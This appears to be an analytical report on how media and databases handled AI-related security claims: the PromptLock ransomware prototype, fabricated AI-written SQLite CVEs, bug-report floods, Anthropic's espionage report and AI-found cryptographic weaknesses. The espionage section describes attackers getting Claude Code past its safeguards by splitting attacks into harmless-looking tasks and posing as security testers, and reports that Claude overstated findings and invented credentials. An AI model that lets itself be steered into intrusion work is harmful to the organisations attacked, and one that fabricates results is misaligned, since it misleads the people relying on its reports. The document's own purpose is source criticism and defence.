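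At least 11 of the 13 headlines had no caveat. SecurityWeek put it in the subheading. *PromptLock First AI-Powered Ransomware Uses Ollama API for Dynamic Attacks* (Apostol, 2025) included it in the opening paragraph, while Infosecurity Magazine's opening used the vaguer phrase "currently in development". The caveat appeared by the third paragraph in ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* and TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, although TechRadar's full headline also included the words "why we should all be worried".

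In six stories, the caveat appeared in the fifth paragraph or later. Paganini (2025), in *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware*, left it for the last paragraph. ITPro's headline, *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, hedged about whether PromptLock was the first of its kind, when readers mostly needed to know whether anyone was using it.

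Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* left out ESET's caveat. Its subheading was "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models", and the article discussed what "ransomware operators" liked about the design. PC Gamer's *Oh goody, the 'first known AI-powered ransomware' has been discovered* took the story from Tom's Hardware, but its writer also read ESET's original post and included the caveat.

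| Text | Where the caveat first appears | Correction after NYU came forward |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | Subheading | Separate story |
| Apostol | First paragraph | None by April 2026 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | First paragraph, as "in development" | Note added 5 September |
| ThaiCERT | Second paragraph | None by February 2026 |
| TechRadar | Second paragraph | None by February 2026 |
| iTnews | Third paragraph | Separate story |
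| PC Gamer | Fifth paragraph | None by February 2026 |
| The Hacker News | Sixth paragraph | Note added 3 September |
| CyberScoop | Seventh paragraph | Separate story |
| Witts | Seventh paragraph | None by September 2026 |
| ITPro | Eighth paragraph | None by late November 2026 |
| Paganini | Last paragraph | None by October 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware | Nowhere | Separate story |

One word is enough to put the caveat in a headline. BleepingComputer used "experimental" in *Experimental PromptLock ransomware uses AI to encrypt, steal data*, and Particle.news used "prototype" in *ESET Uncovers 'PromptLock,' AI-Driven Ransomware Prototype That Generates Its Own Scripts*, a machine-written summary.

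Two of the 13 outlets corrected their original story with a note at the end. Four published a separate story and left the original unchanged, so someone who finds CyberScoop's first article through a search engine won't learn from it that NYU made the program. The other seven stories were still uncorrected on the dates in the table.

Some retellings also introduced new errors. iTnews reported that ESET had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, when ESET had found them there. ThaiCERT worked from CyberScoop's article and credited ESET with a warning about giving AI agents too much access to company systems. CyberScoop had attributed that warning to "researchers in AI security" generally.

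The security company Cyberleaf went furthest, claiming in *Ransomware Has Evolved. AI is the New Weapon* (2025) that OpenAI "shut account access down", but running a downloaded model doesn't require an OpenAI account. Two sentences in the post are almost identical to ones in The Hacker News, including one that dates the model's release to "earlier this month", which was no longer true when Cyberleaf published on 2 September. The Hacker News had also reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, had banned criminals' accounts, so Cyberleaf's writer probably confused the two companies.

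### Who said "in the wild"?

Security researchers describe malware as "in the wild" when attackers are using it against real targets. ESET had said that PromptLock was not being used this way. CyberScoop began its first story by saying ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", and only later added that Cherepanov had seen no sign of attackers using it. *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) also used the phrase and contradicted it further down the page. Perhaps both writers meant only that the file had turned up on a public site, but few readers would take it that way.

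After NYU came forward, news sites treated the phrase as ESET's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* attributes the claim to ESET and corrects it, but gets the program's name wrong. The same freelancer had written the site's original story, which had no caveat. Digital Watch, a digital policy site, reports in *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* that ESET mistook the files for "live malware". In its follow-up, iTnews wrote that ESET had judged them to be functional ransomware from malicious actors, although iTnews's first story had included ESET's doubts.

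NYU's account of the episode also made NYU look good. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Raz blamed the alarm on an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was in use, and argued that this showed such systems could deceive security experts. ESET's experts had guessed within a day or so that it was probably a proof of concept. They hadn't guessed that academics had made it, but that is a smaller failure than the one Raz described. Raz was frank about the benefits, telling CyberScoop that the upload was "a stroke of luck" and that coverage had spread because the prototype was "presented as in the wild".

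ESET still deserves some criticism. When a company announces that it has "discovered" the "first" ransomware of some kind, most people will think of criminals, whatever the second paragraph contains. ESET didn't know who had written the program, yet its press release was largely about cybercriminals. Its defence is that the words were literally true, and Raz and colleagues likewise call their prototype the first of its kind. This defence works for the report, but much less well for the press release.

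ESET's announcement also warned that the technical traces of PromptLock might vary between attacks because the model writes new code each time, and several outlets repeated this. The announcement left out the reassuring detail that the main program stays the same, which lets antivirus software recognise it. Cherepanov explained this in an interview on ESET's website, where he also said that the current version "does not pose a serious threat". ESET published the digital fingerprints of seven sample files. Those files seem to conflict with the statement by Raz and colleagues that they released "no usable ransomware samples", unless "usable" means usable outside their laboratory.

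### Wrong, or early?

PromptLock was not evidence that criminals had begun using AI in ransomware, and it should not be counted as an attack. Better evidence came the next day, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* based the second half of its headline on that report. In the Anthropic case, a criminal used an AI tool to run an operation, whereas PromptLock was a malicious program that prompted a model to generate code.

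Google's analysts later found malware of that second type in real operations. They called it "a new operational phase of AI abuse" and discussed PromptLock as a proof of concept, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. NYU reasonably treats this as confirmation of its warning, although Google's finding was about malware in general rather than ransomware specifically.

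A closer match came in July 2026 with JADEPUFFER, an operation that Sysdig described as autonomous ransomware. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) calls it potentially the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. The operation got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, then stole passwords, spread to other systems and gained higher privileges before encrypting and destroying data. The NYU prototype could not break into systems or spread between them.

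The alarm over PromptLock was about ten months early as a warning of fully automated ransomware attacks, but hardly early as a warning of criminals using AI for extortion. ESET's prediction that criminals would adopt the technique looks accurate. PromptLock itself was still not an attack, and readers in August 2025 could not tell from it how soon attacks would come.

PromptLock remains a standard example. In October 2025, after NYU had come forward, *When AI Turns Against Us*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used it to illustrate how AI "is also being weaponized". In 2026, the security company SonicWall used it to explain how AI ransomware differs from ordinary ransomware, and a prototype is suitable for that purpose.

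*PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, published by the software company Splunk, explains that the program came from an academic study. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, which accompanies its detection rules, calls PromptLock a proof of concept but also "the first known instance of malware" to use generative AI in an attack. ESET had claimed only that it was the first AI ransomware. Splunk's broader claim is wrong by NYU's own account, since Raz and colleagues cite BlackMamba, an earlier prototype that records keystrokes using code a language model writes while the program runs.

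## Invented vulnerabilities in the official databases

On 27 July 2026, MITRE published CVE records for several flaws in SQLite that don't exist. SQLite is a small database program built into most phones and web browsers, so a serious flaw in it could affect many people. Within two days, one of the invented flaws had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in US government data and 10.0 from the software company Red Hat, and the Dutch government had issued an alert about it. The descriptions came from a new GitHub account called "programmervuln".

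JFrog, which sells tools for finding flaws in software components, reported on 30 July that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated and that AI seemed to have written them. A day earlier, SQLite's creator had called the SQLite records "fictitious" in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes convincing tests of six SQLite entries. JFrog published much less evidence that 54 advisories were fabricated or that AI wrote them.

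### One invented flaw

According to its published description, CVE-2026-51302 was a "use-after-free" in SQLite 3.41, a bug in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. This can crash the program or leak data, and an attacker who controls what is now in that block may be able to take over the program. The function sqlite3ReleaseTempReg supposedly released memory that a second function, exprComputeOperands, then read.

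Berger looked up both functions in SQLite's public source code. Version 3.41.0 has no exprComputeOperands, which SQLite's developers added in mid-2025. The other function is real, but it only puts a number on a list so that SQLite can reuse the matching slot. It doesn't free any memory. The advisory also included a proof of concept, a database command that was supposed to trigger the flaw. Berger ran it on a fresh copy of SQLite with a tool that detects memory errors, and it finished normally.

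The other five entries failed in similar ways.

| Entry | Score | Problem with the advisory | Result of running the proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Describes a fix in version 3.51.3, which didn't change the file in question | Not a valid command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Cites two lines of code, but one is a comment and the other requests memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Names a function that version 3.41.0 lacks | Stopped before reaching the relevant code |
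| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines | Stopped before reaching the relevant code |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Gives a real function the wrong number of inputs | Ran normally |

A wrong version number could explain some of these problems, and a real flaw listed under the wrong version would still matter. Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains SQLite for Fedora Linux, considered this possibility on 28 July in a reply to Nair (2026) in *Bug 2507909*. The line numbers in CVE-2026-51296 matched the newest version of SQLite, so Khartskhaev read that code too. It did not contain the reported error, because the function returns immediately after each point where it frees memory.

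Whoever or whatever wrote that entry had therefore probably misread real SQLite code. A careless person with an AI bug-finding tool could have done this in good faith, but the non-existent fix in CVE-2026-51303 is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

### How it got a perfect score

Two public logs help show how the first entry spread. One is *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) from NCSC-NL, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The other, also titled *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), is from OpenCVE, a site that tracks changes to CVE records.

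| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July, 15:41 | The Dutch centre's database picks up MITRE's record |
| 27 July, 16:01 | Red Hat's bug tracker imports it automatically |
| 27 July, 16:17 | The NVD lists it |
| 28 July, 14:29 | A severity score reaches the Dutch database |
| 29 July, 00:27 | Red Hat's assessment follows, with 21 affected products |
| 29 July, 08:59 | The Dutch centre issues an alert |
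| 29 July, 14:24 | Hipp calls the entries fictitious |
| 29 July, 20:27 | The Dutch database adds a 22nd affected product |
| 31 July, 14:34 | MITRE rejects the record |
| 3 August, 07:25 | The Dutch centre withdraws its alert |

MITRE's record had no score and listed the vendor, product and version as "n/a", as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) still shows. There was probably only one assessment behind the critical ratings, although Berger writes that the NVD flagged the entries as critical and that CISA agreed. In OpenCVE's log, the 9.8 appeared together with labels that CISA uses, and the Dutch log shows two scores arriving ten minutes apart, which suggests that one database copied the other. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* also credits CISA with the added details.

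A CVSS score of 9.8 means an attack is easy to carry out over the internet, needs no password or help from the victim, and does the greatest possible harm. An analyst who believed the description could reach that score by following the CVSS rules. The score might have been too high even for a real flaw. SQLite's developers say that every past vulnerability required an attacker who could run database commands or supply a rigged database file, and that few applications allow either.

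The labels included "poc", for "proof of concept", but the author had only posted a command and called it one. The security company VulnCheck reviews proof-of-concept code, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written examples are now common for high-profile flaws. VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a GitHub repository because it contains no attack code.

Red Hat's 10.0 differs from the 9.8 in one of eight inputs, "scope", which records whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable program. Red Hat's published text mostly restated MITRE's description and called the flaw critical, without explaining why the scope input was different. EPSS put the chance of exploitation at about 0.5%.

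The Dutch alert, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), added a new error by stating that the SQLite Consortium had released updates to fix the flaw. Neither MITRE's description nor Red Hat's text mentions any updates, so this may have been a standard phrase. An administrator who trusted the alert would have looked for a fix that did not exist. *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, copies MITRE's text, including its ungrammatical opening, "SQLite 3.41 has a use-after-free vulnerability exists".

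### The missing check

None of these organisations seems to have compared the description with SQLite's source code before passing it on. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains why in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026). Organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's software, including MITRE, work on an "honor system" and trust the requester to have verified the flaw. These organisations often lack the money, the software or the details to reproduce it themselves.

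Hipp says MITRE never contacted the developers, and that it accepts a CVE from anybody but demands validation before taking one down. A commenter in the same thread argues that the programme's rules required MITRE to contact them, since it had assigned these CVE numbers itself. Hipp identified the problem the same morning that analysts' emails about the entries began to arrive, so one message to the developers before publication might have been enough to catch it.

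Berger blames the NVD's backlog, describing NIST as a "reliable safety net" that validated new entries until February 2024. He gives the old system too much credit, because NIST's description of the work doesn't include reproducing flaws. With more time, its staff might have noticed the missing function, but might also have accepted the GitHub page as evidence.

MITRE's explanation in the rejected records is brief. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), a copy held by Luxembourg's response team, gives the reason as "Further investigation showed that it was not a security issue" but doesn't explain how the entry got into the database. The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect less than four weeks later, favour assigning a number when in doubt.

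Software projects can protect themselves by becoming numbering authorities, as the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have done. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, reports that they have since published 57 CVE records and no longer have to deal with bogus ones. He finds the job easy because curl already had a process for assessing reports, but Hipp looked at the application guide and replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Developers also become the first to judge their own mistakes, which is a drawback if they are reluctant to admit them.

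### How good is JFrog's evidence?

JFrog has a commercial reason to show that official severity scores are unreliable. It reported earlier that only 12% of CVEs labelled critical were exploitable, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and that finding helps sell tools for identifying the important flaws. But Berger published the versions, functions, line numbers and test results for the six SQLite entries, so anyone can repeat the work. That wasn't possible with Veriti's 35% or KnowBe4's 82.6%.

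Others reached the same conclusion, some before JFrog. Khartskhaev, replying to Nair (2026) in *Bug 2507902*, had rejected two entries, including one that Berger doesn't discuss in detail. Hipp reported that a random sample contained no valid entries. SUSE, another Linux company, told Hipp that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which labeled them "fabricated". Red Hat did its own analysis and concluded in *CVE-2026-51300* that the flaw did not affect its products.

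The figure of 54 out of 55 has weaker support. The outside checks covered only SQLite, and Berger doesn't list results for the other 49 advisories, explain how JFrog examined them, or identify the one with a real bug. Some of those 49 concern libraw, which reads photo files, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays sound on small chips. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch, which is consistent with JFrog's count, but it could have done so without examining each entry.

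JFrog's main evidence of AI authorship is a result from GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The same doubts apply as with KnowBe4's emails. Someone who had found a real bug could use a language model to write it up, and GPTZero might flag that too. The invented functions and fixes are better evidence, because language models often make such mistakes. The clumsy English in MITRE's record suggests that a person may have written or edited at least part of it. When it withdrew its alert, the Dutch centre called the flaw "very probably" hallucinated by a language model (NCSC-NL, 2026), and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

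### After the rejection

In this case, the press mostly spread the correction, as MITRE had already rejected the records when Constantin and others covered them in August. But the retellings contain familiar errors. The "perfect 10" in Constantin's headline was Red Hat's score, not the US database's. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* conflates the two scores. Noqta's *AI Slop CVEs* (2026) wrongly says all 55 entries were about SQLite, and a Czech headline, AbcLinuxu's *55 kritických bezpečnostních chyb v SQLite je jenom AI slop*, also calls them all critical. SC Media reported that the 49 entries outside JFrog's six concerned only libraw and ESP32-audioI2S, but at least two were about SQLite.

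Hyrax's *Fake SQLite CVEs Rated 9.8 Critical Made It Into NVD* (2026) reports that all 54 CVEs appeared in the US government's feeds, but Coopersmith wrote on 31 July that only some had been published. At least eight SQLite entries were public by then, including the one in Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, which came out on 30 July, a day after Hipp's warning. Baba Aissa (2026) writes in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* that Hipp's persistence got the top-rated entry removed, but Hipp credits pushback from others and complains that MITRE ignores SQLite's developers.

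The NVD removed its scores within an hour of the rejection, but other databases were slower or less thorough. OpenCVE's page still shows "10.0 Critical" above the notice not to use the record, and the machine-readable version of the withdrawn Dutch alert also keeps the 10.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-51300* shows that entry as critical and doesn't mention its withdrawal. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026) reproduces Red Hat data from 4 August that lists four products as "fixed" and one as still affected. A program that reads only the score or the product list would continue to treat these flaws as real.

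Security scanners compare the software on a company's computers with the product names and versions in a database. For three of JFrog's six entries, the NVD data named SQLite 3.41.0 in a form that scanners can read, so a scanner using those data could have flagged any machine with that version. Gaps in the other records would have made a match less likely. Some of the wasted work is visible in Red Hat's *Bug 2507555 (CVE-2026-51303)* (2026), which has five further tickets attached to one invented flaw.

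Berger also warns that AI coding agents told to fix such a flaw might search for a function that doesn't exist and make needless changes. This is plausible, but JFrog didn't test it and gives no example. Constantin still presents agents as the systems most likely to be fooled. The one reported use of AI on these entries is evidence against this, since Claude identified them as fabricated. But SUSE was presumably asking whether the flaws were real, and an agent told to repair one may not check.

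Models do have trouble with a related task, recognizing that code is safe when it looks dangerous. Amazon Web Services built a set of 14,822 code samples, many of them of this kind, and tested 12 models on it. False positives "pile up", according to the headline of Pogorelec's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). Amazon had removed the samples that models found easy, so the models would probably do better on ordinary code.

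### Bug reports at Apple and curl

Most reports of flaws go to the software's maker first, and makers have received far more false ones since language models became common. In curl's bug bounty programme, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), so the developers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to more than 20. A program can write a plausible report in seconds, but Khartskhaev had to read the code and try the attack before dismissing two such reports.

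Apple responded by limiting how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, although they can request a higher limit at any time. The limit stopped Bynario, a seven-person Italian company that had reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks and tried to submit five. One of the flaws Bynario found, now CVE-2026-43760, let someone who could already log in to a Mac's screen-sharing service take full control of the machine.

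The quota kept Bynario from filing the flaw, so Apple's staff didn't overlook it in a pile of fakes. Bynario had reached the quota because it was submitting so many reports itself. TechSpot's full headline nevertheless says the flaw "got lost in the noise", and Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, makes much the same claim.

Both articles rely on the same Financial Times story, and much of the account comes from Bynario, which benefits from the publicity. Neither gives the source of the estimate that the flaw was worth up to $200,000 on the black market, or the length of the delay. Apple confirmed the quota and the reason for it, and said it had since contacted Bynario. Apple normally assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, so the CVE number is better evidence of a real flaw here than it was for SQLite.

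### Real flaws in the same flood

Bynario's finds were not unusual. The last two versions of Chrome before August 2026 together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 combined. TechSpot treats this as a benefit of AI-assisted bug hunting. Even jericho.blog's *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine* (2025), which dismisses most AI bug hunting as "certified slop", accepts that some companies find real vulnerabilities this way.

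Google's AI agent Big Sleep also found a real flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, a memory error that affects every version before 3.50.2, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29558* (2025). An administrator who replaced SQLite 3.41 with a current version because of the false alerts would have fixed this flaw too.

Hipp advised people to assume that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake. This advice was reasonable for the batch but risky as a general rule. A day earlier, the Linux project Mageia had released fixes for two real vulnerabilities, one that could crash SQLite and another that could leak information (*Updated sqlite3 packages fix security vulnerabilities*, 2026).

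Both of Mageia's descriptions identify the exact change to SQLite's code that fixed the problem. Berger lists the lack of such a reference as a warning sign, and here that check separates the real flaws from the invented ones. This check and Berger's other quick test, whether SQLite's own list of vulnerabilities includes the entry, work less well for a new flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

If JFrog is right that one of the 55 advisories described a real bug, MITRE's mass rejection seems to have included that advisory too. JFrog didn't say which one it was, so users of the affected program can't tell whether they still need to fix the bug.

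## Claims that outsiders could not check

Anyone could test the invented SQLite flaws, because SQLite's source code is public. In three other cases, the people making the claim withheld the evidence. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-backed group had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the affected algorithms.

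Anthropic confirmed part of Cathedral's claim, and Britain's cybersecurity agency vouched for the cryptographic discovery. The espionage report came with no outside confirmation.

### The espionage report

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November as a web post and a 13-page report. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, which it attributed "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

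The operators chose the targets and built a program that ran Claude Code. The program split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, searched for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people had to step in at perhaps four to six points per campaign.

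It isn't clear what the 80–90% is a share of. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical work" but put the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". It said it had analysed the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity, but didn't show the calculation. In its two worked examples, the human share of the time was smaller, at about 3–5%. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Building the program and choosing targets might account for the rest of the human share, but those aren't tactical work.

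Anthropic's web post broadened the claim to 80–90% of "the campaign". The law firm Paul Weiss told its clients that Claude had executed 80–90% of "the operation", and SecurityWeek's headline used only the top of the range, 90%.

The web post also weakened a caveat. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check every success it claimed. In the post, the company wrote only that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Fortune (2025) quoted the milder version. Anyone who read only the post would think Claude was a more reliable hacker than Anthropic's investigators found.

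### The corrected speed

Anthropic originally wrote in its post that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. A day later it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note at the bottom of the page. The first figure was hundreds of times too high. The full report seems to have been right from the start, since a copy saved on 13 November already gives "multiple operations per second". A reporter who opened the report that day could have noticed that it disagreed with the post.

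The correction lets readers see which version each outlet used. Fortune, Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Claude AI Used by Chinese-Back Hackers in Spy Campaign* (2025) and CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign* give the corrected speed. Dataconomy, SecurityWeek, the legal information site LexisNexis and CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank) give the old one. These seven aren't a random sample, so the four-to-three split is weak evidence about the press as a whole.

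The four outlets with the old figure may have copied it accurately before Anthropic changed it. Dataconomy gives it as a direct quotation. Anthropic's note at the bottom of its page would not have alerted reporters who had already filed their stories. SecurityWeek, which had corrected its story on the "ChatGPT vulnerability" within days, still had the old speed in August 2026. Fortune's story is dated 14 November, the day of the correction, so it may have the new figure only because of its timing.

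CFR also changed "requests" to "actions" and wrote as if the hackers had wanted to break into Anthropic's systems, when they had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations. Piracy Monitor's headline, *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*, contains the same error.

Anthropic wrote that the speed of the requests "proves" an autonomous model was at work. Several requests per second do show that nobody was typing or approving each one. But ordinary software routinely sends requests that fast, so the speed can't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

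### No indicators of compromise

Veriti had published 14 addresses used in attacks, and ESET had published the fingerprints of seven files. Anthropic published neither kind of indicator, and security researchers complained that they could not look for the group on their own networks or check Anthropic's account.

Others doubted that Claude was capable of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers their doubts, including those of Dan Tentler, a security specialist who spoke to the technology site Ars Technica. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on a University of Melbourne website, accepts that many steps in a break-in resemble programming, which Claude Code does well. It objects that the attackers seem to have got more reliable work out of Claude than other users do.

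This objection was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now. If Sysdig's account is right, the JADEPUFFER ransomware operation of July 2026 went further than the campaign Anthropic reported, with less human help. Anthropic also hadn't claimed that the tool was reliable, since it reported that Claude made things up and that most of the roughly 30 targets kept the attackers out.

The complaint about indicators is stronger, although a list of addresses would have shown less than the critics hoped. A company could have used one to check whether GTG-1002 had been in its network. Checking whether Claude or a person had chosen the commands would have been much harder, because the best evidence is in Anthropic's records of what the attackers typed and what Claude replied. A victim's logs can help, as when Bitdefender inferred the use of AI from the timing of commands in the attack on a British school,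 but the victim first has to know which log entries belong to the attacker.

Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". The group had also relied mostly on freely available tools, which many defenders can already detect. These points make the lack of a public list easier to defend, but they don't support the attribution to China, for which Anthropic gave no evidence, not even a link to a group that other security companies track. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) did better. It described another group, GTG-20006, as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that ENISA's faulty footnote called APT29, and published a name that one of the operators used online. Other companies can compare such details with their own files.

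In late November 2025, within two weeks of the report, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared at a hearing on 17 December that also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Unlike a newspaper, a committee can ask a company for confidential evidence, so it could supply some of the outside checking that the report lacked, but public testimony from the company that made the claim doesn't provide that checking.

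### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, eleven months after the espionage report, the trade site eSecurity Planet published *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. The article reported Cathedral's claim that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the intruders had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

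Cathedral, a startup that sells security, benefits if the break-in looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. The points on which they agree are therefore fairly solid. Anthropic had no reason to invent an intrusion into its own systems, so its admission is better evidence that Cathedral got in than anything Cathedral could have published alone. Anthropic's judgement that the risk was small deserves less trust because it serves the company's interests.

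The admission doesn't establish how much the AI agents did by themselves. Anthropic could tell from its logs what the intruders opened and when, but Cathedral has the records of what its agents decided and where its staff helped. In the espionage case, Anthropic had records of what the AI did but only a partial view of what happened inside the victims' networks. To check either claim fully, someone would need both the AI's records and the victims'.

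### Two cryptographic findings in one week

Most encryption on the internet depends partly on RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

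On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an unreleased Claude model. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on module lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the work to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, who published their assessment on the same day as the papers.

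CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is important in theory and harmless for now. The attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each block in the lattice. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, so making the blocks bigger would add less security than they had thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of either standard, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

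CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, likewise concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

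The second finding became public on 2 December. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said this was because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries didn't pose an "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

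Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement, which said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also brought their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

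### How the findings got mixed up

The NSA's warning was not about the lattice papers, but for a day after it came out, even careful reporters couldn't tell. In *Feds*, published in The Record, Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote that the connection was unclear and gave two reasons to doubt it. The NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance still recommended the lattice-based standards.

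Other outlets put the two stories together without such a warning. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, CNBC reported both in one story and used the word "crack" for the lattice method, and rumours then spread that no encryption was safe. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported the British government's response to the NSA, then gave Anthropic's earlier method as background. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) combined the lattice papers with the NSA's call for a faster switch.

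CyberScoop's first story on the lattice papers, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), was calm and accurate, explaining that the papers weakened the mathematics only slightly. But two days later, the summary line of *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) added that "researchers expect attacks to improve". That appears to be CIRG's remark about the lattice attack, moved to a story about a different discovery.

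Some of the mixing made the news look better than it was. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an aggregator's page, places the NSA's warning above an older post in which WIRED assured readers that Anthropic's research didn't affect the encryption in wide use today. WIRED was right about the lattice papers, but its post reads like a rebuttal when it appears under a warning about encryption in current use.

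The two responses from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are confusing for anyone who thinks there was one discovery. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the agency's reassurance on 2 December. The next day, the NCSC confirmed a new threat to encryption. NIST's statement did not make things clearer. It opened with "Recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", but its reassurance covered only Anthropic's published research.

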